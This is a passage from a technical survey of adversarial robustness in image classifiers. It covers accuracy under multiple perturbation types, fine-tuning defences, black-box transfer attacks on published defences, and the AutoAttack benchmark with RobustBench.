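Union accuracy assumes that the attacker picks one kind of change for each image. A more inventive attacker could rotate a picture slightly and also add a little noise. Tramèr and Boneh gave this attacker a fraction β of one limit and 1 − β of the other, so that more of one change always meant less of the other. These are the results for models trained with the max strategy:

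| Dataset | Kinds of change | Union | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing two Lp changes adds little because networks are nearly linear close to an image. A linear classifier's score changes by w · r when the input changes by r, where w is its list of weights. For a mixture,

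w · (β·r₁ + (1 − β)·r₂) = β·(w · r₁) + (1 − β)·(w · r₂).

The combined effect is a weighted average of the two separate effects, so it can't exceed the larger one. If the full L∞ change lowers the score by 6 and the full L1 change lowers it by 4, half of each lowers it by 5.

The effect of a rotation or shift isn't proportional to its size, so this argument doesn't apply to rotations and shifts. In the artificial task, an attacker may do enough harm by swapping the strong feature with one neighbouring position, which uses only 2 of the N positions the limit allows. With N = 49, that leaves about 96% of the L∞ limit for noise.

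Mixing two Lp changes can also reduce accuracy more than using either one alone if the classifier is far from linear. Suppose the artificial task has an L∞ limit of 0.03 and an L1 limit of 3, and the strong feature is correct 97.7% of the time. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a non-linear classifier with a union accuracy of at least 65% under these limits, so the 50% ceiling in Theorem 1 depends on the sizes of the changes. An attacker who mixes the changes can use two-thirds of the L∞ limit to move the mean of every weak feature to zero, and one-third of the L1 limit to set the strong feature to zero. The altered inputs then contain no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than 50%.

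Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, objected that dividing one budget between the two changes makes the attacker unreasonably weak. They argued that a rotated picture looks the same to a person with or without the L∞ noise, so they allowed the full L∞ change on top of the full rotation and shift. Under this attack, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained on the union fell from 49.86% to 14.25%, and that of an MNIST model from 91.25% to 44.52%. These falls are not directly comparable with those in the table, because this attacker can make a larger total change as well as combine the two kinds.

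Rowe and colleagues also proved that no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against their attacker in a version of the artificial task, although one can exceed 99% on unaltered inputs. They noted that deeper networks might do better. They trained their best CIFAR-10 model by choosing at random among L∞ changes, rotations with shifts, and combinations of the two. Its accuracy was 35.33% under the combined attack and 49.17% under the union. Training only on combinations gave at most 25.79% under the combined attack.

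Even the 35.33% may be too high. The attack first chose the most harmful rotation and shift, then added noise only to the resulting image, so it could miss a milder rotation that would have worked better with noise. The choice of noise attack also mattered, since the same model appeared to have 40.24% accuracy when PGD replaced a stronger gradient attack.

### Fine-tuning an existing robust model

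Joint training required too much computation for the largest networks. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) instead took models already trained against one distance and trained them for three more passes through the CIFAR-10 data, or one more through ImageNet. Each batch used either an L1 or an L∞ attack, and L2 attacks were unnecessary.

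They could leave out L2 because of a geometric result from their 2019 work on certificates. If a linear classifier gives the same label throughout an L1 ball and an L∞ ball, it also gives that label throughout their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains both. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L∞, the largest L2 ball inside this hull has a radius of about 0.61, which exceeds the usual L2 limit of 0.5. The largest inside the two balls alone has a radius of only 0.22. The argument relies on the same near-linearity that makes mixed Lp attacks weak, so for neural networks it is only a rule of thumb.

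The method chooses the attack for each batch according to the model's recent errors:

probability of an L1 attack = e₁ / (e₁ + e_∞),

where e₁ and e_∞ are the error rates on recent training batches. With error rates of 92% for L1 and 34% for L∞, it would choose L1 about 73% of the time.

Croce and Hein compared this with other methods by fine-tuning the same L∞-trained ResNet-18 for three passes. In the table, "MSD" tries an L1, an L2 and an L∞ step at every stage of the attack and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

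| Fine-tuning method | Union accuracy | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | – |
| One of three distances at random | 41.0% | 161 |
| Average of three | 40.6% | 479 |
| Worst of three | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 42.6% | 306 |
| L1 or L∞ only | 42.2% | 160 |

The last three scores are too close to rank, since they varied by up to 0.8 points between runs, but the two-distance method took about a third as long as training on the worst of three.

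Their best CIFAR-10 result came from a much larger network, originally trained against L∞ with extra data. Three passes of fine-tuning raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its L1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% and its L2 accuracy from 66.9% to 78.2%, but its L∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. Someone comparing the two versions by L∞ accuracy alone would have chosen the original.

On ImageNet, one pass raised the union accuracy of an L∞-trained vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) from 2.7% to 26.7%. Its L∞ accuracy fell from 41.7% to 36.4%, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 72.8% to 68.0%.

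These scores come only from strong gradient attacks. Croce and Hein had found such attacks accurate for adversarially trained models, but the MNIST result is a reason to add a gradient-free attack whenever training combines several distances.

### Union accuracies up to 2026

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tried to reduce the loss of L∞ accuracy during fine-tuning. They attack each image under both L1 and L∞, train on the more harmful result, and add a penalty:

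Loss = L_max + λ · KL(p_∞ ‖ p₁).

Here p_∞ and p₁ are the model's class probabilities for the two altered images, and KL measures how far apart they are. The penalty applies only to images that the model still labels correctly under the L∞ attack. It encourages the model to give the same answer under L1, so that it learns to resist L1 changes while keeping the robustness it already had. With this method, Jiang and Singh reached union accuracies of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with a further step that adds useful weight updates from ordinary training, reached a union accuracy of 44.6% under AutoAttack.

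*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) added a term that reduces correlations between the network's weights. On a ResNet-18, the term raised the union accuracy of Jiang and Singh's method from 59.1% to 59.9% at one set of limits and from 37.1% to 37.5% at another.

The second set had an L2 limit of 1.5, far above the radius of 0.61 in Croce and Hein's argument. Their two-distance method did badly there, as the geometry would suggest. It kept 52.9% accuracy under L1 and 41.0% under L∞ but only 25.5% under L2, so its union accuracy was also 25.5%. Training on the worst of the three distances reached a union accuracy of 35.6%. Leaving L2 out of training is therefore safe only when the L2 limit is small enough.

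Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, keep several specialised versions of some layers, called experts, and use a small router to choose one for each input. Simply combining specialised models is risky, because an attacker can steer an L∞-altered image to the expert trained for L1. Zhang and Wang take candidate experts from a curve of weight settings between an L1-trained and an L∞-trained network. To reduce the risk, they exclude any candidate whose accuracy under its worst distance is more than two points below the best candidate's. Their union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 15.86% and 37.52% for the better of two earlier methods.

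These numbers don't form a single ranking, because the limits, datasets and networks differ:

| Method | Dataset | L∞ limit | L2 limit | L1 limit | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | – | 7.8 | 61.1% |
| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 51.2% |
| Jiang and Singh | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 53.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 59.9% |
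| Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 37.5% |
| Zhang and Wang | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 18.2% |
| Croce and Hein | ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 255 | 26.7% |
| Zhang and Wang | ImageNet, 100 classes | 4/255 | 2 | 75 | 39.7% |

The 61.1% from 2019 is the highest figure in the table, but it was measured with an L∞ limit half the usual size and leaves out L2. The CIFAR-10 results at the usual limits improved by about two points from 2022 to 2024.

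Models trained against one distance are still vulnerable to changes measured by others. In *Auto-ART* (2026), ten models from a public leaderboard lost an average of 23.5 points when the test changed from L∞ alone to the worst of several distances. The size of the loss depends on the network, though. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares algorithms for updating a network's weights. With the standard algorithm, a wide ResNet trained against L∞ on CIFAR-10 had a union accuracy of 8.0%, and joint training on L1 and L∞ raised it to 37.7%. For a vision transformer, joint training raised union accuracy only from 28.1% to 29.6%. Transformers trained against L∞ alone don't always do this well, since the ones that Croce and Hein fine-tuned on ImageNet had only about 3% accuracy under L1 before fine-tuning.

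Joint training can also fail late in a run with little sign of it in an L∞ test. In one run with the Muon algorithm, the best saved version of a larger wide ResNet had 40.0% accuracy under L∞ and 47.7% under L1. By the end of training, L∞ accuracy had dropped only to 37.9%, but L1 accuracy had dropped to 11.1%, and union accuracy had gone from 39.2% to 11.1%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by ten points over the same period.

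### Changes that the training left out

Croce and Hein also tested whether training on several Lp distances helps against other kinds of change. They attacked CIFAR-10 models with eight attacks that none had been trained on: changes to a few pixels, patches, picture frames, artificial fog, artificial snow, a striped noise pattern, elastic distortion, and altered JPEG compression. The L∞-trained model classified 2.0% of images correctly under all eight attacks, and the best model trained on a single distance did so for 8.6%. The model trained with their two-distance method reached 15.9%, the highest of the ten models compared.

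The model trained on several distances averaged 40.4% accuracy over the eight attacks, compared with 30.5% for the L∞-trained model. Training on more distances therefore improved accuracy against unfamiliar changes, but an attacker who could choose any of the eight attacks could still fool the best model on 84% of images. Jiang and Singh report 26.1% for their method against a different set of unfamiliar attacks.

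## Nine later defences tested without access to their internals

From 2018 to 2020, designers of new defences usually tested them with white-box attacks and few or no black-box ones. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) attacked nine of these defences, most of them from leading conferences, without using their parameters or gradients. They used the datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes in ten classes).

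### Training a substitute on the defence's own answers

The main attack is a transfer attack that adapts to the defence. The attacker has some of the training images and can submit pictures to the defence, which returns only a label. The attack works as follows:

1. Submit every image and replace its original label with the defence's answer.
2. Train a substitute network on the relabelled images.
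3. Copy each image, change every pixel of the copy by 0.1 in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the assigned label, and add the copies to the set.
4. Go through these steps four times, then run a white-box attack on the last substitute and submit the results to the defence.

The training set doubles each time, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images trains the last substitute on 400,000. Mahmood and colleagues also ran a "pure" black-box attack, in which the attacker trains the substitute on the original labels and never queries the defence.

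They made adversarial examples on the substitute with six gradient methods, each in a targeted and an untargeted version. The untargeted momentum iterative method (MIM), a relative of PGD that carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, was the most effective against an undefended network.

They measure each defence by its accuracy under attack minus that of an undefended network under the same attack. They write the result as a percentage, but it is a difference in percentage points. On CIFAR-10, for example, one defence raised accuracy from 25.9% to 44.3%, which is a gain of 18.4 points but a relative increase of 71%. The table gives the gains under untargeted MIM when the attacker has all the training data, and the change in accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

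| Defence | Method | Gain, CIFAR-10 | Gain, Fashion-MNIST | Unaltered CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz (8 networks) | Unanimous vote of networks with different secret transformations | +66.7 | +80.9 | −17.1 |
| The Odds are Odd | Statistical test on noisy copies of the image | +31.9 | +2.4 | −21.4 |
| BaRT (4 transformations) | Random sequence of image transformations | +18.4 | +27.3 | −17.7 |
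| Feature Distillation | Modified JPEG compression | +13.8 | −4.3 | −21.5 |
| ComDefend | Compression and reconstruction by neural networks | +8.4 | +7.4 | −4.3 |
| Distribution Classifier | Second classifier applied to results from randomly resized copies | −1.0 | −1.1 | −9.6 |
| Error Correcting Codes | Several networks that output a code word | −3.0 | +7.4 | −3.7 |
| Ensemble Diversity (ADP) | Several networks trained to differ in their wrong answers | −11.2 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
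| k-Winners-Take-All | Discontinuous activation function | −12.4 | −4.8 | −5.3 |

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points under every attack. The exceptions were BUZz and Odds on CIFAR-10, and BUZz and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST.

Three of the four researchers had also designed BUZz. It rejects an image when its networks disagree, and a rejected adversarial image counts as a success for the defence. Rejections also deprive the attacker of training data, because the attack discards any image without a usable label. The result doesn't cover a white-box attacker, who would know the secret transformations.

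The measure also left a defence almost no room to show improvement against the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose examples transferred so poorly that the undefended CIFAR-10 network kept about 99% accuracy.

The attack grew stronger with more data. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies under untargeted MIM:

| Attacker's training data | Undefended | k-Winners-Take-All | BaRT (4) | BUZz (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
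| 1%, with queries | 79.3% | 77.5% | 73.3% | 99.3% |
| 25%, with queries | 59.7% | 33.9% | 52.5% | 97.1% |
| 50%, with queries | 42.6% | 18.5% | 46.2% | 94.7% |
| 100%, with queries | 25.9% | 13.5% | 44.3% | 92.6% |
| 100%, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% | 44.5% | 89.2% |

### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All keeps the k largest signals in a layer and sets the others to zero, whereas an ordinary activation function treats each signal separately. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient describes it only very close to the original image. White-box attackers had already got around this deliberate gradient masking with 400 steps of PGD and a better way of averaging the gradient.

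The designers also claimed that their networks resisted transfer attacks better than ordinary ones, based on a test in which the attacker could not query the defence. In the equivalent test by Mahmood and colleagues, accuracy was 38.5% for the defended network and 38.4% for the undefended one. The defended network's accuracy fell to 13.5% when the attacker could query it and use the answers to train a substitute. The substitute is an ordinary network with a usable gradient, and it learns where the defence's classifications change.

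Mahmood and colleagues describe the defence as about as good as no defence or slightly worse. They attribute the CIFAR-10 shortfall to the defended network's lower accuracy on unaltered images, which they trace to a different software library. That lower accuracy accounts for about five points. Under MIM, the defended network was 12 to 26 points behind the undefended one whenever the attacker had at least a quarter of the data, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

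### Barrage of Random Transforms

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies randomly chosen transformations to each image, in random order and with random settings. The transformations include swirling, zooming, added noise, JPEG compression and colour changes. The classifier has to be retrained on transformed images to recognise them at all. BaRT's designers had tested it with white-box attacks, including one that combined BPDA and EOT, but not with any black-box attack.

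The number of transformations hardly affected accuracy under attack, but it greatly affected accuracy on ordinary images. These are CIFAR-10 results for an attacker with all the training data:

| Maximum transformations | Unaltered images | Untargeted MIM |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 92.8% | 25.9% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 39.8% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 44.3% |
| 7 | 61.1% | 42.6% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 38.2% |

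By Goodfellow's rule, D / (D + G), BaRT with four transformations improves overall accuracy only when attacked images make up more than 17.7 / (17.7 + 18.4), or about 49%, of the total. The threshold is 78% for BaRT with ten transformations and 20% for BUZz with eight networks. Against an attacker with only 1% of the data, BaRT with four transformations scored six points below the undefended network, so in that case it lowers overall accuracy whatever the share of attacked images.

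BaRT performed better on Fashion-MNIST. Six transformations raised accuracy under MIM from 11.1% to 41.7% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 15 points. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose the transformations separately for each dataset.

### Rankings that changed with the attacker

Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that only query the defence, because even slight randomness can defeat them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), a slightly earlier study, shows how much that omission matters. It tested 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. The 15 attacks use 12 different methods, because three gradient methods count as both white-box and transfer attacks. Where a defence masked its gradients, the white-box attacks used an approximate or averaged gradient.

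The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at an L∞ limit of 8/255. BIM is PGD without a random start. NES estimates gradients from the model's scores, much as SPSA does. NATTACK uses the scores to learn which random changes tend to cause errors. Both NES and NATTACK could query the model up to 20,000 times per image.

| Model | White-box BIM | Transferred BIM | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
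| Mądry's adversarial training | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Random self-ensemble | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| JPEG compression | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble Diversity (ADP) | 12.2% | 71.4% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

Random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions. It came fourth of the eight models under white-box BIM and first under NES. Testing with NES alone would have overstated its accuracy by 56 points. Dong and colleagues think the random outputs make the estimated gradients useless. On ImageNet, randomised defences also did well against query attacks. One of these defences was random resizing, whose accuracy the 2018 audits had reduced to about 1% or less.

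For Ensemble Diversity, by contrast, the white-box attack, BIM, overstated robustness. Accuracy was 12.2% under BIM and 2.4% under NATTACK, so BIM missed errors on at least 9.8% of the images. On Mądry's model, the accuracies under the two attacks were within 0.3 points of each other, which agrees with the 2018 comparison of PGD and SPSA.

The transfer column makes an undefended network look as robust as an adversarially trained one, probably because of the choice of substitute model. Dong and colleagues made the examples on the TRADES model (and used Mądry's model to attack TRADES) because examples from the weaker models rarely fooled these two. Later work found that examples from robust models are poor at fooling undefended ones.

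The ranking also depended on the size of the permitted change. TRADES was more robust than Mądry's training at an L∞ limit of 0.05 but less robust at 0.15. Because 0.15 is almost five times the usual limit, the reversal matters little for ordinary tests, but Dong and colleagues use it to argue for plotting accuracy over a range of limits. The adversarially trained models were the most robust overall, and Dong and colleagues found that their robustness extended to L2 attacks, unlike that of Mądry's MNIST network.

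### Black-box attacks on adversarially trained models

Mahmood and colleagues excluded adversarial training because designers can add it to almost any defence and it would have obscured what each defence contributed. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on two ImageNet ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, at an L∞ limit of 4/255. They then extended the tests to nine robust models from a public leaderboard.

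The table gives the success rates of three recent attacks. LGV crafts adversarial examples using many slightly different versions of one substitute model. BASES adjusts how much weight it gives each of several substitutes based on the target's outputs, and TREMBA searches a small space of changes learned from substitutes. Swin-L is a large transformer and the highest-ranked model on the leaderboard.

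| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |

Square Attack, a random search guided by the model's scores, was the best black-box method against the robust models. It succeeded on 20.58% of images for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, 16.05% for the ResNet-50 and 8.65% for Swin-L. The models ranked in the same order under the white-box benchmark AutoAttack, which succeeded on 50.53%, 43.84% and 25.98% of images. For these models, a strong white-box test did predict resistance to black-box attacks. A black-box test alone would have missed many errors, since Square Attack's success rate on the ResNet-50 was 28 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's.

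The second-ranked model on the leaderboard, which combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, was an exception. It did worse against seven of the black-box attacks than much lower-ranked models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the attacks exploited the ordinary network, which resembles the undefended substitutes. This changes the ranking for an attacker who relies on transfer, but it isn't evidence that the model's AutoAttack score was too high.

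The two studies' results are compatible because the defences work differently. Most of the nine in *Beware the Black-Box* transform the image, combine several networks or disrupt the gradient. These defences can still fail on inputs close to those that fool an ordinary network, so an attacker can find such inputs with a substitute model. Adversarial training removes many of the errors near the original images. Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this account, since NATTACK reduced accuracy to 0.0% for JPEG compression but only to 48.6% for Mądry's adversarially trained model.

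The two studies also used different attacks. Djilani and colleagues mostly used ready-made substitute models, while Mahmood and colleagues trained theirs on the target's outputs. Neither study tested an adversarially trained model against a substitute trained this way, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from the defences.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked eight defences that purify an image by filtering it, compressing it or rebuilding it with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. They ran a simple PGD attack through one diffusion purifier and tested the resulting images on the others. At an L∞ limit of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

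All the purifiers passed their output to the same classifier, so this attacker knew more than a complete outsider would. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because adversarial examples made using weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers.

### Choosing the substitute

Djilani and colleagues also replaced the ordinary substitutes with adversarially trained ones. The success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55% for BASES and from 0.53% to 8.16% for the GHOST attack. The change lowered success against the undefended ResNet-50 by an average of 35 percentage points. Robust models' gradients resembled each other more than they resembled those of ordinary models, even when the robust models had quite different designs.

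*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) confirmed this with nine attacks and 181 models. On CIFAR-10, undefended substitutes reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by 49.2 points more than the best defended substitute did. Against defended targets, even the least effective defended substitute beat the undefended ones by 4.6 points. Benchmarks that use only undefended substitutes can therefore understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

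Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a company may gain security by hiding whether its model has a defence. The benefit depends on the attacker having few attempts, because someone who can submit two images can make one using a substitute model with a defence and the other using a substitute without one.

### Queries, data and stopping times

A black-box result also depends on how much information the model returns for each query. Suya and colleagues compared attacks that try to produce a chosen label within 10,000 queries. The best attack given only labels succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks given the score for every label almost always succeeded. More information doesn't always help, though, since an attack they adapted to use the top label's score mostly did worse than one that didn't use it.

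Access to substitute models matters as much. In one test, Square Attack needed an average of 2,317 queries. Trying examples from four substitute models first, and using Square Attack only on the remaining images, reduced the average to 117.

Suya and colleagues also point out that real attackers are likely to have plenty of data that only roughly resembles the target's training set, and that researchers have hardly studied this case. Every attacker in *Beware the Black-Box* had images from the training set itself, even the one with only 1% of the data. That attacker's low success is therefore weak evidence of how well someone with a large collection of similar pictures would do.

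Transfer attacks can also stop too early. Researchers commonly run targeted ones for about 40 iterations. One such attack rose from under 20% success to nearly 80% when Suya and colleagues let it run longer. It had fooled the substitutes almost at once, so success on them couldn't show when to stop. But longer runs don't always help. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked after about ten iterations, although the loss on the substitute continued to rise.

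A generous distance limit can distort a transfer test in the opposite direction. Many studies allow an L∞ change of 16/255 and count any wrong label as a success. Wang and colleagues argue that a change this large may simply damage the picture, so many models fail without sharing a weakness. They recommend a limit of 4/255, or attacks that must produce a particular label. They count only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

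## The standard test since 2020 and what it leaves out

Scores are hard to compare when research groups choose their own attacks, limits and stopping times. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist had overestimated robustness. They blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defence, and proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

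### The four attacks

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, however many remain. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole L∞ ball, so that it can explore the ball before refining the result with shorter steps. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then. After halving, it restarts from the best image found so far.

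The two versions use different loss functions. The first uses cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Its gradient is

(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ·∇zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the logit for class i. If the model is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Suppose a model has three classes with logits 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Then p_y is about 0.98, and the attack has a usable gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the label of any image, but in ordinary single-precision arithmetic the gradient becomes exactly zero.

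The second version uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which avoids this problem:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, DLR is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, with or without the factor of 100. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and runs it towards each of the nine wrong classes that the model considers most likely.

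The third attack, FAB, also follows gradients, but it looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the highest loss within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores.

### How Square Attack searches

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, wanted an attack that gradient masking could not affect. SPSA also needs only scores, but it uses them to estimate a gradient. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. The L∞ version works as follows:

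1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, change every pixel in the square to either ε above or ε below its original value.
3. Submit the image and compute the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest other score.
4. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen. Otherwise, restore what was there before.
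5. Repeat with smaller squares until the model gives a wrong label or the queries run out.

The area of the square halves eight times during the run. If the first squares cover a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, they are 16 pixels wide. They are 11 pixels wide after the first halving and one pixel wide by the end.

At every step of the attack, each pixel value differs from the original by the full ε, except where that would put it outside the valid brightness range. Andriushchenko and colleagues had observed that successful L∞ attacks usually end with such changes. They chose squares because convolutional networks process images in small patches. An L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes to all pixels, so the L2 version removes the change from one window to allow a larger change in another.

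On ImageNet, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier L∞ attack of its kind. This made it efficient enough to include in a standard test, and AutoAttack runs it with a limit of 5,000 queries per image.

### How far published scores fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers, and 48 of them scored lower than their designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The other model scored 0.03 points higher than its published figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation. In nine tests of randomised models, accuracy was between 5.9 and 37.7 points lower than published. For these tests, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that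 a little randomness makes the model classify the image correctly again.

The table gives the accuracy of six models under each attack. The limits are L∞ 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's training (CIFAR-10) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
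| Mądry's training (MNIST) | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (CIFAR-10) | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Atzmon et al. (CIFAR-10) | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang et al. (CIFAR-10) | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan et al. (CIFAR-10) | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

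Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one model. On the model by Pang et al., the cross-entropy version of APGD reduced accuracy only to 89.48%, while the DLR version reduced it to zero. FAB caused no errors in k-Winners-Take-All beyond those the model already made on unaltered images. The DLR version of APGD was the most reliable, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack.

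Square Attack, a black-box attack, gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, on all nine MNIST models. On k-Winners-Take-All, which is designed to mask its gradients, it reduced accuracy 12 points further than the best gradient attack. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, however, it left accuracy nine points higher than the gradient attacks did. Testing with only one of the two kinds of attack would therefore have overstated the robustness of one of these two models.

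The white-box score for Mądry's CIFAR-10 training again fell only slightly, by three points. Many newer defences that had been presented as improvements on Mądry's training scored lower than it did under AutoAttack.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks more than 120 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed L∞ and L2 limits. To enter, a model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop for each image. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without removing many errors. The rules exclude JPEG compression and thermometer encoding for their gradients, random resizing for its randomness, and Defense-GAN and the ABS models for their per-image optimisation. RobustBench makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised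 smoothing.

The rules don't exclude every model that masks its gradients. k-Winners-Take-All, for example, has non-zero gradients and no randomness, so it would qualify. AutoAttack also flags results that may overestimate robustness, and the maintainers invite other researchers to attack those models with their own methods. The leaderboard then shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

For ordinary adversarially trained models, these further attacks have sometimes barely changed the scores. In 2021, adding another strong attack lowered the scores of the three highest-scoring CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.06 points. That attack also follows gradients, so the result isn't fully independent evidence. Adversarially trained models can also have masked gradients. *Auto-ART* cites work from 2025 that found them in TRADES under some training settings.

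Robust accuracy under L∞ attacks has risen since 2020. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a model trained with Mądry's method keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the highest-scoring model in *Auto-ART*'s selection from the March 2026 leaderboard keeps 71.07%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 kept 27.6%. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ImageNet models on 1,000 images, and the best kept 53.9%.

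### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

By 2020, most designers accepted that they should test their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no defences had been tested this way in 2017, a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by the time they wrote. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences before knowing whether they could break them, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Four of the thirteen were also among the nine defences in *Beware the Black-Box*: k-Winners-Take-All, The Odds are Odd, Error Correcting Codes and Ensemble Diversity.

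For their adaptive attacks, the designers had often copied attacks that broke an earlier defence, without changing them to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Their attacks were simpler than the designers' own and usually consisted of plain gradient descent on a better-chosen loss function.

One common fault was a loss function that didn't measure whether the attack had succeeded. The image with the highest loss did not necessarily fool the defence, so some of these attacks would have failed even with a perfect search, and more steps or restarts could not have repaired them.

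Defenses that detect adversarial images called for a different attack objective. An attacker can choose a natural image from another class and alter the original until the network's internal activations match those of the chosen image. The detector then has little to distinguish the altered image from a natural one, so the objective doesn't need a separate term for evading the detector.

In some cases, a black-box attack was the best way to optimise the loss, even though the attacker had the full model. Tramèr and colleagues therefore treated black-box methods as tools for a white-box attacker. They also found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

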